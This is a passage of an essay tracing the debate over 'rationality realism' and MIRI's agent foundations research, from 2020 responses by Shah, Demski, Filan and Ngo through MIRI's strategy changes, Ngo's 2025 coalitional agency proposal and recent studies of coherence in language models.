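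Shah replied that the assumptions have to be about the system people build. If the theory is imprecise and the system is at least a level above it, it is hard to state the right assumptions and nearly impossible to be very confident in them. This is a good objection to relying on a theory of ideal agents, but it also applies to being confident in trained networks, which was close to Demski's reason for wanting a theory.

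Daniel Filan, a researcher who had interned at MIRI, thought people often build on imprecise theories. Theories of management are crude, but he believed that advice based on them makes companies in developing countries considerably more productive. He also said the founders of the United States designed a government from an incomplete theory of liberty. Shah answered that both examples were one level above their theories.

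Filan's other example is harder to answer in that way. Transistors in a computer can fail, so the simple theory of logic gates is slightly wrong about any real chip. The computer still works because its designers made the higher layers tolerate some failures. Similarly, an economist may have a good model of a market even if some traders are irrational, as long as their mistakes are uncorrelated.

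The example shows that layers need not fail together, as the multiplication above assumes. But designers can allow for errors only if they know roughly how common the errors are and whether they tend to coincide. Filan accepted a version of this condition, since he was talking about theories that come with "error bars". Shah doubted that a mathematical theory of rationality would have useful error bars. He noted that theories of why deep learning works on new examples did not give tight bounds where deep learning had been most successful.

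### Evolution has an exact equation

Filan also asked why everyone was treating evolution as the vague science, when it has results like the Price equation. The equation gives the change in the average value of a trait from one generation to the next. If offspring inherit the trait unchanged, it is:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is the value of the trait, w is fitness (the number of offspring) and w̄ is average fitness. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is the average of w × z minus the product of the two averages. It is positive if organisms with more of the trait have more offspring.

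Suppose half the members of a population have a trait (z = 1) and leave three offspring each, while the other half lack it (z = 0) and leave one each. Average fitness (w) is 2 and the average trait value is 0.5. The average of w × z is (3 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 2 = 1.5, so the covariance is 1.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5. The average trait value therefore rises by 0.5 / 2 = 0.25. Counting the offspring gives the same answer, because three in four have the trait and the average is 0.75.

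The prediction is exact, but it takes fitness as given. A biologist still has to measure how many offspring each type leaves, or control the environment to determine it. Shah was happy with that. He wrote that a theory can have a complicated input if people can estimate it well, and he agreed that the essay would have been better without the example of fitness.

The equation weakens Ngo's analogy more than his conclusion. Ngo had pointed out that no equation gives an organism's fitness in terms of its traits. But mechanics has no equation that gives a horse's mass in terms of its anatomy either, so physicists weigh the horse. Both sciences have exact laws with measured inputs. However, a horse's fitness, unlike its mass, changes between a meadow and a desert. A measurement of fitness may therefore be useless in a new environment, and AI developers particularly want to know how a system will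 behave in conditions they haven't tested.

Demski suggested that Ngo should have contrasted momentum with the bystander effect, the social psychology finding that people are less likely to help someone when others are present. Models of evolution are "fake" in some ways, since they tend to assume that generations never overlap and mating is completely random, but they are quite mathematical. Demski expected theories of agency to be like these models.

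### Perfect rationality

Ngo liked the review and admitted that he had conflated understanding how something functions with understanding its nature. People can learn how electricity functions by relating voltage, current and resistance, even if they don't know that it is a flow of electrons. Knowing its nature helps them with cases that are puzzling when they think in terms of circuits. Ngo had thought that MIRI was trying to understand how intelligence functions, but he now thought it was trying to understand the nature of intelligence first.

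Ngo still thought MIRI was looking in the wrong place, at the limit of perfect rationality. Einstein had learnt a lot from thought experiments about extreme speeds, but Ngo wasn't sure whether anyone could have discovered evolution similarly, by imagining organisms that live for arbitrarily long or have arbitrarily many children. Malthus had perhaps done something like it with populations, but even people who know the theory of evolution can't make sense of "perfect fitness". Ngo suspected that perfect rationality was equally incoherent. He had written about "rationality" and not "intelligence" because one can say that Y is more intelligent than X without supposing that perfect intelligence exists.

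He therefore proposed separating two hypotheses. "Intelligence is intelligible" would be about how lawlike the best description of how intelligence works is, and "realism about rationality" would be about how well defined intelligence is in the limit. Someone could easily accept that intelligence is fairly lawlike but doubt that the limit makes sense. Ngo later added a note to his essay calling this comment a better summary of his view.

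Demski partly agreed. He had recently turned to "partial agency", which concerns systems that optimise in some respects but not in others. A forecaster, for example, should adjust its predictions to fit the world without trying to make them come true. Demski wanted to break the idea of agency into parts that were "less fake", and was confused that others at MIRI and elsewhere seemed less interested in this.

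But Demski denied that MIRI's earlier work was about perfect rationality. Ngo had grouped logical induction with AIXI, whereas Demski thought its main contribution was to make rationality more bounded. The logical induction algorithm works like a betting market on mathematical statements, with the price of each statement serving as its probability. The traders are programs that look for patterns in the prices. The algorithm sets prices so that no trader running in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. If it can't yet calculate a distant digit of π, it learns to give each of the ten possibilities a probability of about 0.1, because a trader could exploit any persistent bias. Demski saw this as a theory of how a reasoner improves rather than an ideal for it to approach.

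He said much the same of embedded agency. An agent that is smaller than its world can't hold a complete model of it.

Demski granted that logical induction still takes massive computing power, because MIRI starts with idealised rationality and tries to "drag it down to Earth". Ngo replied that this approach wouldn't achieve much if the starting point was incoherent. He thought that if AIXI isn't useful to study, its time-limited version probably isn't either. Demski also disliked the time-limited version, but he thought the starting point had proved useful, since probability theory began with games of chance and statisticians now use it everywhere.

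Demski is right that logical induction is not a theory of a perfect reasoner. But its main guarantees are about the long run and don't show how soon the reasoner will be sensible about any particular question. Ngo was worried about the AI systems people would actually build, so he could reasonably reply that long-run guarantees are also too far removed from those systems.

### What people meant by "realism"

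Filan believed in some form of rationality realism. He expected there to be a theory of bounded rationality about as neat as electromagnetism, which also requires facts about materials when people apply it. If he stopped believing this, he would be more interested in experiments on deep learning and less interested in learning theory and probabilistic forecasting.

Demski asked why it mattered whether rationality was as real as electromagnetism or only as real as fitness. Filan wasn't sure whether it would end up closer to electromagnetism or to population genetics. He had instead been imagining an alternative in which theories of rationality could be no more precise than theories of liberalism or explanations of why England had an industrial revolution first. Demski said he would reject this kind of "irrealism", but that it would make a big difference if it were true.

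Whether realism was a crux for Demski therefore depended on what kind of theory counted as realist. He could do without a theory of rationality like electromagnetism, but not without one like population genetics. Filan found the term "rationality realism" so vague that he called himself an anti-realist about it. The two disagreed greatly about how subjective a theory of rationality should be. Filan was troubled that AIXI's probabilities depend on the choice of programming language, while Demski took such dependence as a reason not to expect a theory like electromagnetism.

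### Three cases for the research

In *Plausible cases for HRAD work* (June 2020), Issa Rice, posting as riceissa, tried to establish what the dispute was about. The post gives three possible reasons for making HRAD the top priority in alignment: deconfusion, building an agent from a precise theory, and predicting what any agent will do. Rice and Manheim later listed these three cases and a fourth.

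Rice borrowed Demski's distinction between building agents and predicting their behavior. Demski expected that people would eventually be able to build agents from the ground up. He thought their predictions about agents in general would be much more approximate, because no one can be sure what a system will learn from a complex problem. He suspected that Ngo had read claims about building as claims about prediction.

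Rice summarised the case for HRAD as a logical formula, A and (B or (C and D) or E), where:

- A: research on making machine learning systems safe is not promising
- B: even an imprecise theory of rationality helps to align AI
- C: people can find a precise theory of rationality
- D: they can use it to help align AI
- E: they can find a precise theory that predicts arbitrary agents

Realism in the sense of Ngo's original essay is mainly about C, which decides the matter only if A and D are true and B and E are false. Neither Shah nor Demski had to settle C, because Shah, who was optimistic about machine learning safety, could reject the case by denying A, and Demski could accept it by affirming A and B.

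Ngo's reply fits the formula less well, because the formula doesn't distinguish between ways of arriving at an imprecise theory. He was "very excited" about deconfusion and wanted imprecise theories of intelligence, so he more or less accepted B. But he disliked the idea of reaching such theories through precise technical research, and thought HRAD should draw more on cognitive science and less on maths and logic. He also acknowledged that his past criticisms of HRAD had sometimes missed the cruxes of the people working on it.

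Shah clarified that he thought some deconfusion was important, such as getting clear about whether people could unplug a dangerous AI, because that is directly about safety. HRAD seemed to him further from the systems people would build. He was more optimistic about Kosoy's work because its plans were about the final AI system.

Kosoy preferred to classify theoretical research by the strength of the guarantee it offers. Her best plan was to get guarantees as solid as those in cryptography, and her second was to build a practical algorithm modelled on a provably safe one. Both were much like the hopes she had described to Ngo in 2018. Her third was to have rigorous models of every possible failure and informal arguments that an algorithm avoids them. She thought a sane civilisation would wait for the best plan, but that in practice people should use the best one available when competing projects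 become too dangerous to ignore. Predicting arbitrary agents seemed too ambitious to her, because analysing arbitrary code is almost always intractable. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, said he was mainly working towards such predictions and expected to succeed.

David Manheim objected to Rice's definition of a precise theory as one that can support two or more further levels. Manheim argued that adding levels always loses accuracy, however exact the original theory is, but that a precise theory lets people calculate how much. Economists know that the model of the rational agent is wrong, but they have some idea how wrong, so they can build on it. They can't build on the findings of behavioural economics in the same way, because they don't know how the errors in those findings affect a whole market. Filan's example of the transistors depends on the same ability to calculate the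 loss.

Rice and Manheim turned the post into their 2022 paper. They kept the definition Manheim had criticised but allowed that precision comes in degrees. They added the modest case that HRAD produces some useful insights, and put "AI safety matters" at the front of the formula. They included the objection that HRAD might do harm by making AI more capable, which Wei Dai had given as a reason for no longer working on decision theory. They found no MIRI researcher who had defended HRAD as a way to predict arbitrary agents, although some critics seemed to attribute that view to MIRI.

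Rice and Manheim concluded that most people in the debate saw value in a portfolio of approaches to AI safety. The formula can't show how much of that portfolio should go to HRAD, because it only determines whether HRAD should come first.

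## After 2020: MIRI's choices, Ngo's change of mind and tests on AI models

Shah had doubted that researchers would develop a theory of ideal agents in time to affect real AI systems. MIRI eventually gave up most of its research for much the same reason, but it never concluded that no such theory existed.

### What MIRI stopped, and why

MIRI had two research programmes. Agent foundations was the older one, and in 2017 MIRI started another that engineers could help with. Nate Soares wrote in 2018 that the new programme's aims included finding new low-level foundations for optimisation, as an alternative to gradient descent, which trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its numbers to reduce its errors. Systems built on these foundations were meant to be transparent from the start. The researchers wrote software to test their intuitions, much of it in the programming language Haskell,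 and kept the technical details private. Soares thought the new programme tackled the same sort of problem as agent foundations, and that people who weren't excited about logical induction probably wouldn't be excited about this either.

Soares accepted that engineers could reach AGI without a theory, just as evolution produced human intelligence without one. But evolution selected people for spreading their genes, and they ended up wanting ice cream and using birth control. He feared that gradient descent would likewise produce minds with goals their makers hadn't chosen.

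Soares's hopes for deconfusion drew heavily on examples where there was a precise mathematical theory to find. Cantor made sense of infinity, Maxwell reduced hundreds of pages of Faraday's notes to three lines, and calculus formalised what Archimedes had worked out by intuition. Soares's main example without precise mathematics was the discussion of AI risk itself, which had become much less muddled since 1998.

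Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the newer programme had "largely failed" by December 2020. He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. They stopped partly because they thought AGI might come before slow work could produce results. Soares wasn't sure whether they had carried out the programme badly, the subject was too hard, or the underlying theory was flawed. Only the last would count against realism, and many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory.

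Research on agent foundations continued, and MIRI named two theoretical frameworks as its most interesting public work of 2020. One was Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, in which the boundary between an agent and its environment depends on how one divides up the situation. The other was infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alex Appel to describe reasoners whose hypotheses may not include the true world.

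In January 2024 MIRI (2024) announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and the median forecast in a poll of most of its researchers put AGI nine years away. The public had also responded better than expected to warnings about extinction. MIRI now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. Soares and Yudkowsky had also come to believe that people should enhance human minds first and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. Someone could be that pessimistic about today's researchers and still be very optimistic about the theory. Lisa Thiergart, a colleague, disagreed with the new priorities and wanted MIRI to use its experience in agent foundations to produce theoretical frameworks for regulation.

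The agent foundations team left at the end of June 2024. MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that this type of work would produce significant results in the time available. Abram Demski wrote more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had "eliminated" the team and that he had been out of a job for over a month.

One commenter on the announcement asked why MIRI, if it wanted a pause in AI development, wouldn't fund the research that the pause would leave time for. A staff member replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations in particular. He thought it was good that the research existed. His answer suggests that time wasn't the whole reason, though he didn't say what else was.

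None of MIRI's strategy statements from 2020 onwards mentions Ngo's essay or the review of it, and I can find no sign that the debate influenced MIRI's choices. By the end of 2025, MIRI had a communications team and a governance team, and was doing a small amount of alignment research (MIRI, 2025). According to its *Research* page, MIRI focuses on halting the development of increasingly general AI, and alignment research is a fairly small part of its work.

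MIRI did not abandon general claims about powerful minds. In a discussion of its 2025 fundraiser, a critic complained that MIRI's argument had barely changed since the days before deep learning. Duncan Sabien, who works for MIRI, replied that Yudkowsky's argument had never depended on the choice between deep learning and older methods. On this view, any system able to do things like ending all wars would be very hard to make safe, whatever its architecture. Similarly, someone watching a strong chess program can predict that it will win without being able to predict its moves. The critic answered that the danger must depend on how the technology works. This is close to the old dispute about realism, except that MIRI now needs a general theory to justify a halt rather than to design a safe machine. A rough theory might be enough for that if it is right about the danger.

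### Who carries on

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey whose compilers spent about two hours on each entry, gives an idea of who still does this research. Under agent foundations, it lists Demski, Alex Altair, Sam Eisenstat, Thane Ruthenis, Alfred Harwood and a few others. Demski also works on "tiling agents", the problem of how an aligned system can modify itself without becoming unaligned. John Wentworth, David Lorell and others study natural abstractions, a theory of how minds form concepts and whether one mind's concepts can be translated into another's. Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda has the equivalent of about three full-time researchers.

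These groups are tiny. Altair estimated in a comment on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* that his own group, Dovetail, had averaged two full-time researchers that year.

The 2025 survey lists Ngo among people looking for alternatives to aligning a single agent.

### Ngo looks for a theory

Ngo was still arguing the sceptical side in late 2021, in a series of written conversations with Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky thought that utility and consequentialism (choosing actions for their outcomes) belonged to a deep theory, comparable to thermodynamics, which lets an engineer reject a perpetual motion machine without inspecting its gears. Ngo expected a theory that deep to have made surprising predictions in advance, and he asked which ones the theory of utility had made.

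In March 2025, after leaving OpenAI, Ngo published a sketch of his own theory. He wanted a single mathematical framework for how agents understand and influence the world. He also wanted it to be "scale-free", meaning that it would apply equally to the parts of a person's mind, a whole person, a company and a country.

Ngo thought expected utility maximisation worked well for one-off choices among fixed options, but less well for agents that learn. It treats beliefs and goals as separate, whereas real agents build both from the same concepts. Someone whose concept of a "fair wage" changes will believe different things about their employer and want different things. Agents also pick up many habits by trial and error, before they have any beliefs about why the habits work.

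Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, handles the first problem better. In this theory, the brain is a stack of layers, each of which predicts the activity of the layer below. When a prediction conflicts with sensory input, the brain can revise the prediction or act to make it come true. A goal is then a prediction so hard to revise that it is easier to change the world to match it.

Expected utility maximisation is a special case of this if one ignores the value of gathering information. The utility of an outcome is then the logarithm of the probability that the agent's goals assign to it. Suppose an animal "predicts" with probability 0.9 that it will be fed and 0.1 that it will go hungry. The utilities are ln 0.9 ≈ −0.11 and ln 0.1 ≈ −2.30. An action with an 80% chance of food has an expected utility of about −0.54, and one with a 50% chance has about −1.20, so the animal takes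 the first.

Ngo thought active inference lacked a way to describe conflict between goals. Economists can describe two agents bargaining with or cheating each other, but he knew of no equivalent for the goals inside a single active inference agent. He therefore proposed "coalitional agency", in which every agent is made of subagents that cooperate and compete, and those subagents are made of smaller ones. Ngo acknowledged that the broad idea was already in Marvin Minsky's *Society of Mind* (1986), and he hoped to formalize it.

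### Sharing a cake

Ngo's main example shows what he thinks goes wrong when expected utility maximisers merge. Alice and Bob each value cake in exact proportion to how much they get. They want to build one agent to act for both. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi implies that, under assumptions that seem reasonable, the new agent's utility function must be a weighted average of theirs.

Let Alice's weight be w and her share of the cake be a, so that Bob gets 1 − a. The merged agent maximises

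w × a + (1 − w) × (1 − a) = (1 − w) + (2w − 1) × a

No value of w makes the agent prefer an even split. If w is more than ½, the total rises with Alice's share, so she gets the whole cake. If w is less than ½, Bob gets it all. If w is exactly ½, the total is ½ however the cake is divided, so the agent has no preference and a tiny bribe could decide which split it picks.

Tossing a coin doesn't solve the problem, because an expected utility maximiser can't prefer a coin toss between two options to the better of the two, so it can't value the toss for being fair. The loser would also have a strong incentive to break the deal. Ngo concluded that the merged agent should be a decision procedure that each subagent does best by following honestly, like "I cut, you choose". Other examples are giving each subagent its own kind of decision to make, picking a subagent at random to make each decision,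 or letting them vote.

He then approached the same idea from active inference. The subagents would settle their predictions in a betting market, bid against each other for the right to carry out a plan, and vote on what counts as a good result. He conjectured that expected utility maximisers bargaining over how to make decisions would often arrive at a similar system. One could read the agent's beliefs from the market prices and its goals from the votes.

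For the market, Ngo pointed to Garrabrant's work on induction, also known as logical induction. In 2020 he had grouped logical induction with AIXI as a study of perfect rationality, but five years later he used it as a component of his own theory.

### Objections to coalitions

The cake example depends on the assumption that Alice and Bob never tire of cake. If each extra slice is worth less than the last, a weighted sum can produce a compromise. For example, if the weights are equal and each person's utility is the square root of their share, an even split scores √0.5 + √0.5 ≈ 1.41, while giving everything to one person scores 1. A commenter on the essay made this point, and added that even people who never tire of cake might agree in advance to give it all to whoever turns out to be cheaper to supply, because each would expect more cake on average than from an even split.

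Ngo agreed with all of this but thought such deals would fail in practice. Each party would have a reason to exaggerate the cost of supplying it, and whoever learned that they were getting no cake would want to leave. He wrote that defenders of expected utility treat these problems as messy details, but he took them as hints that the theory is missing something.

Another commenter objected that two AIs would reject a merger if another would be better for both. The mergers that can't be improved on in this way are the ones that produce an expected utility maximiser. This is broadly right if the parties know what they want, can foresee the outcomes and can bind themselves to the deal. Ngo's argument is about agents who can't do these things, and he still has to show that his procedures serve them better. A third commenter thought coalitions unnecessary, because a single agent can choose to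 listen to others and act as a coalition would want.

Ngo himself pointed out that if subagents vote by a lottery, in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, they have a reason to compromise but also a reason to start with extreme demands. He was "pretty confused" about how active inference chooses actions, and called the proposal vague and tentative. It had no central theorem and no predictions, so it was not yet a precise theory of the kind Shah had asked about.

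### "Something very close" to realism

In an August 2025 post, *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*, Altair tried to explain why his research involves no experiments. He wrote that agency, like computation, doesn't depend on what a system is made of. Turing didn't need laboratory results to work out what a computer can do. Altair thought researchers already had enough information about agents and lacked only understanding.

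In a long comment underneath, a critic argued that people remember elegant mathematics that later proved useful and forget the far larger amount that never did, and that the theory of computation may be an unusually lucky case. The critic added that researchers do have agents to study, in humans and current AI models, and that a theory that explained nothing about either would be hard to trust about a future AGI. As support, the critic quoted Ngo's old reply to Villiam about sociologists and venture capitalists.

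Altair answered that he constantly worried about whether his assumptions matched reality. He said that after more than three years he didn't yet have a theory ready to test, and that he wouldn't be surprised if it took a few more. That is a reasonable description of early theoretical work, but it also means nobody can yet tell from results whether the research is on the right track. Another commenter doubted Altair's history, saying that Turing had been solving a problem in pure mathematics and the computers came later. If so, the example supports Altair's method more than his account of Turing's motives.

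About a month later Ngo joined the discussion and wrote that he had changed his position "dramatically". He now endorsed "something very close to" rationality realism, though he would have to reread his essay to see how close. He thought people should treat sociology, ethics and related fields much more like physics. This reversed his reply to Villiam, in which he had used sociology as an example of a field where physics was the wrong model. The critic's argument about forgotten mathematics doesn't depend on Ngo's support.

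Ngo now clearly accepts the first of the nine ideas, that there is a simple and powerful theory of intelligence. His remark about ethics brings him much closer to the idea that some moral reasoning is simply correct, although he compares ethics to physics rather than to mathematics. He also seems to believe that there is a principled theory of decisions, but not that it is expected utility maximisation.

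Ngo has changed his mind less about contradictions. In his theory, a mind normally contains conflicting goals, and a good decision procedure manages them without merging them into one utility function. He is stricter about beliefs, because a subagent that spots a logical inconsistency in the market can profit by correcting it. His 2025 comments don't make clear what he now thinks of the remaining ideas: objective degrees of belief, Kolmogorov complexity, Aumann's theorem, extrapolated volition and the forecast that AGI will be an agent. Market prices depend on who is trading and how much money they have to bet with, which fits poorly with a single objective degree of belief, but he did not draw that conclusion.

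His change of mind is therefore narrower than the word "realism" suggests. In 2018 he thought a much smarter mind might still be oddly modular, and took this as a reason to doubt that a simple theory could describe it. In 2025 he still thought minds were modular, but expected the theory to be about how the modules work together. In 2020 he had already separated the question of whether intelligence is lawlike from the question of whether perfect rationality makes sense.

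### Do more capable models become more coherent?

In 2019 David Krueger, an AI researcher, asked whether AI systems tend to become more like ideal rational agents as they become more capable, even if nobody designs them to. He called this "convergent rationality". If this tendency exists, a theory of ideal agents should describe advanced AI increasingly well, however it is built.

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues looked for signs of this in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and checked how well a single utility function could reproduce each model's choices. The fit was better for more capable models. But forced choices can make a model appear to have preferences it lacks, and a model's answers to a questionnaire may not match what it does during a long task.

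*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) looked at mistakes instead. It tested a conjecture by the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein that more intelligent entities behave less coherently. If a model makes the same mistake every time, it may be pursuing the wrong goal. If its mistakes vary from one attempt to the next, they look more like industrial accidents. The study separates the two with a standard formula:

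error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a bias of 3 and no variance, so its squared error is 9 and its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has no bias, because its answers average 10. Its squared error is also 9, but all of it comes from variance, so its error-incoherence is 1.

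The longer models spent reasoning, the more of their error came from variance. The effect of model size differed between experiments, but larger models were more incoherent in several. In an artificial environment built to check the results, variance became the main source of error as models grew.

These results count against a strong version of convergent rationality, but the measure is easy to misread because it is a ratio. For example, a small model might have a squared bias of 8 and a variance of 2, and a larger one might have 1 for each. Error-incoherence then rises from 0.2 to 0.5, even though variance has halved and total error has fallen from 10 to 2. The larger model is more consistent in the ordinary sense and more often right. Both studies can be correct, because a model may have stable preferences between outcomes and still make erratic mistakes while trying to bring one about.

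Neither study tests whether intelligence has a simple theory. Coherent choices might come from the human writing that models learn from, or from the training their developers add, rather than from a general law about minds. Incoherent behaviour can also have a very simple explanation. If two of Ngo's subagents took turns at random, the agent's answers would vary a great deal, but a one-line rule would explain this. Such tests are more useful for finding out whether expected utility maximisation is a good enough approximation for current AI systems.

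Realists would have better evidence if a theory of ideal reasoning predicted something about real models before anyone had tested it. Cole Wyeth offered a possible case in the discussion under Altair's post. He had predicted that language models, without special training, would be reasonably good at anticipating data drawn from the simplicity-weighted mixture of programs that AIXI uses, and they apparently are. Wyeth called the connection "very loose" and was working on a better example.
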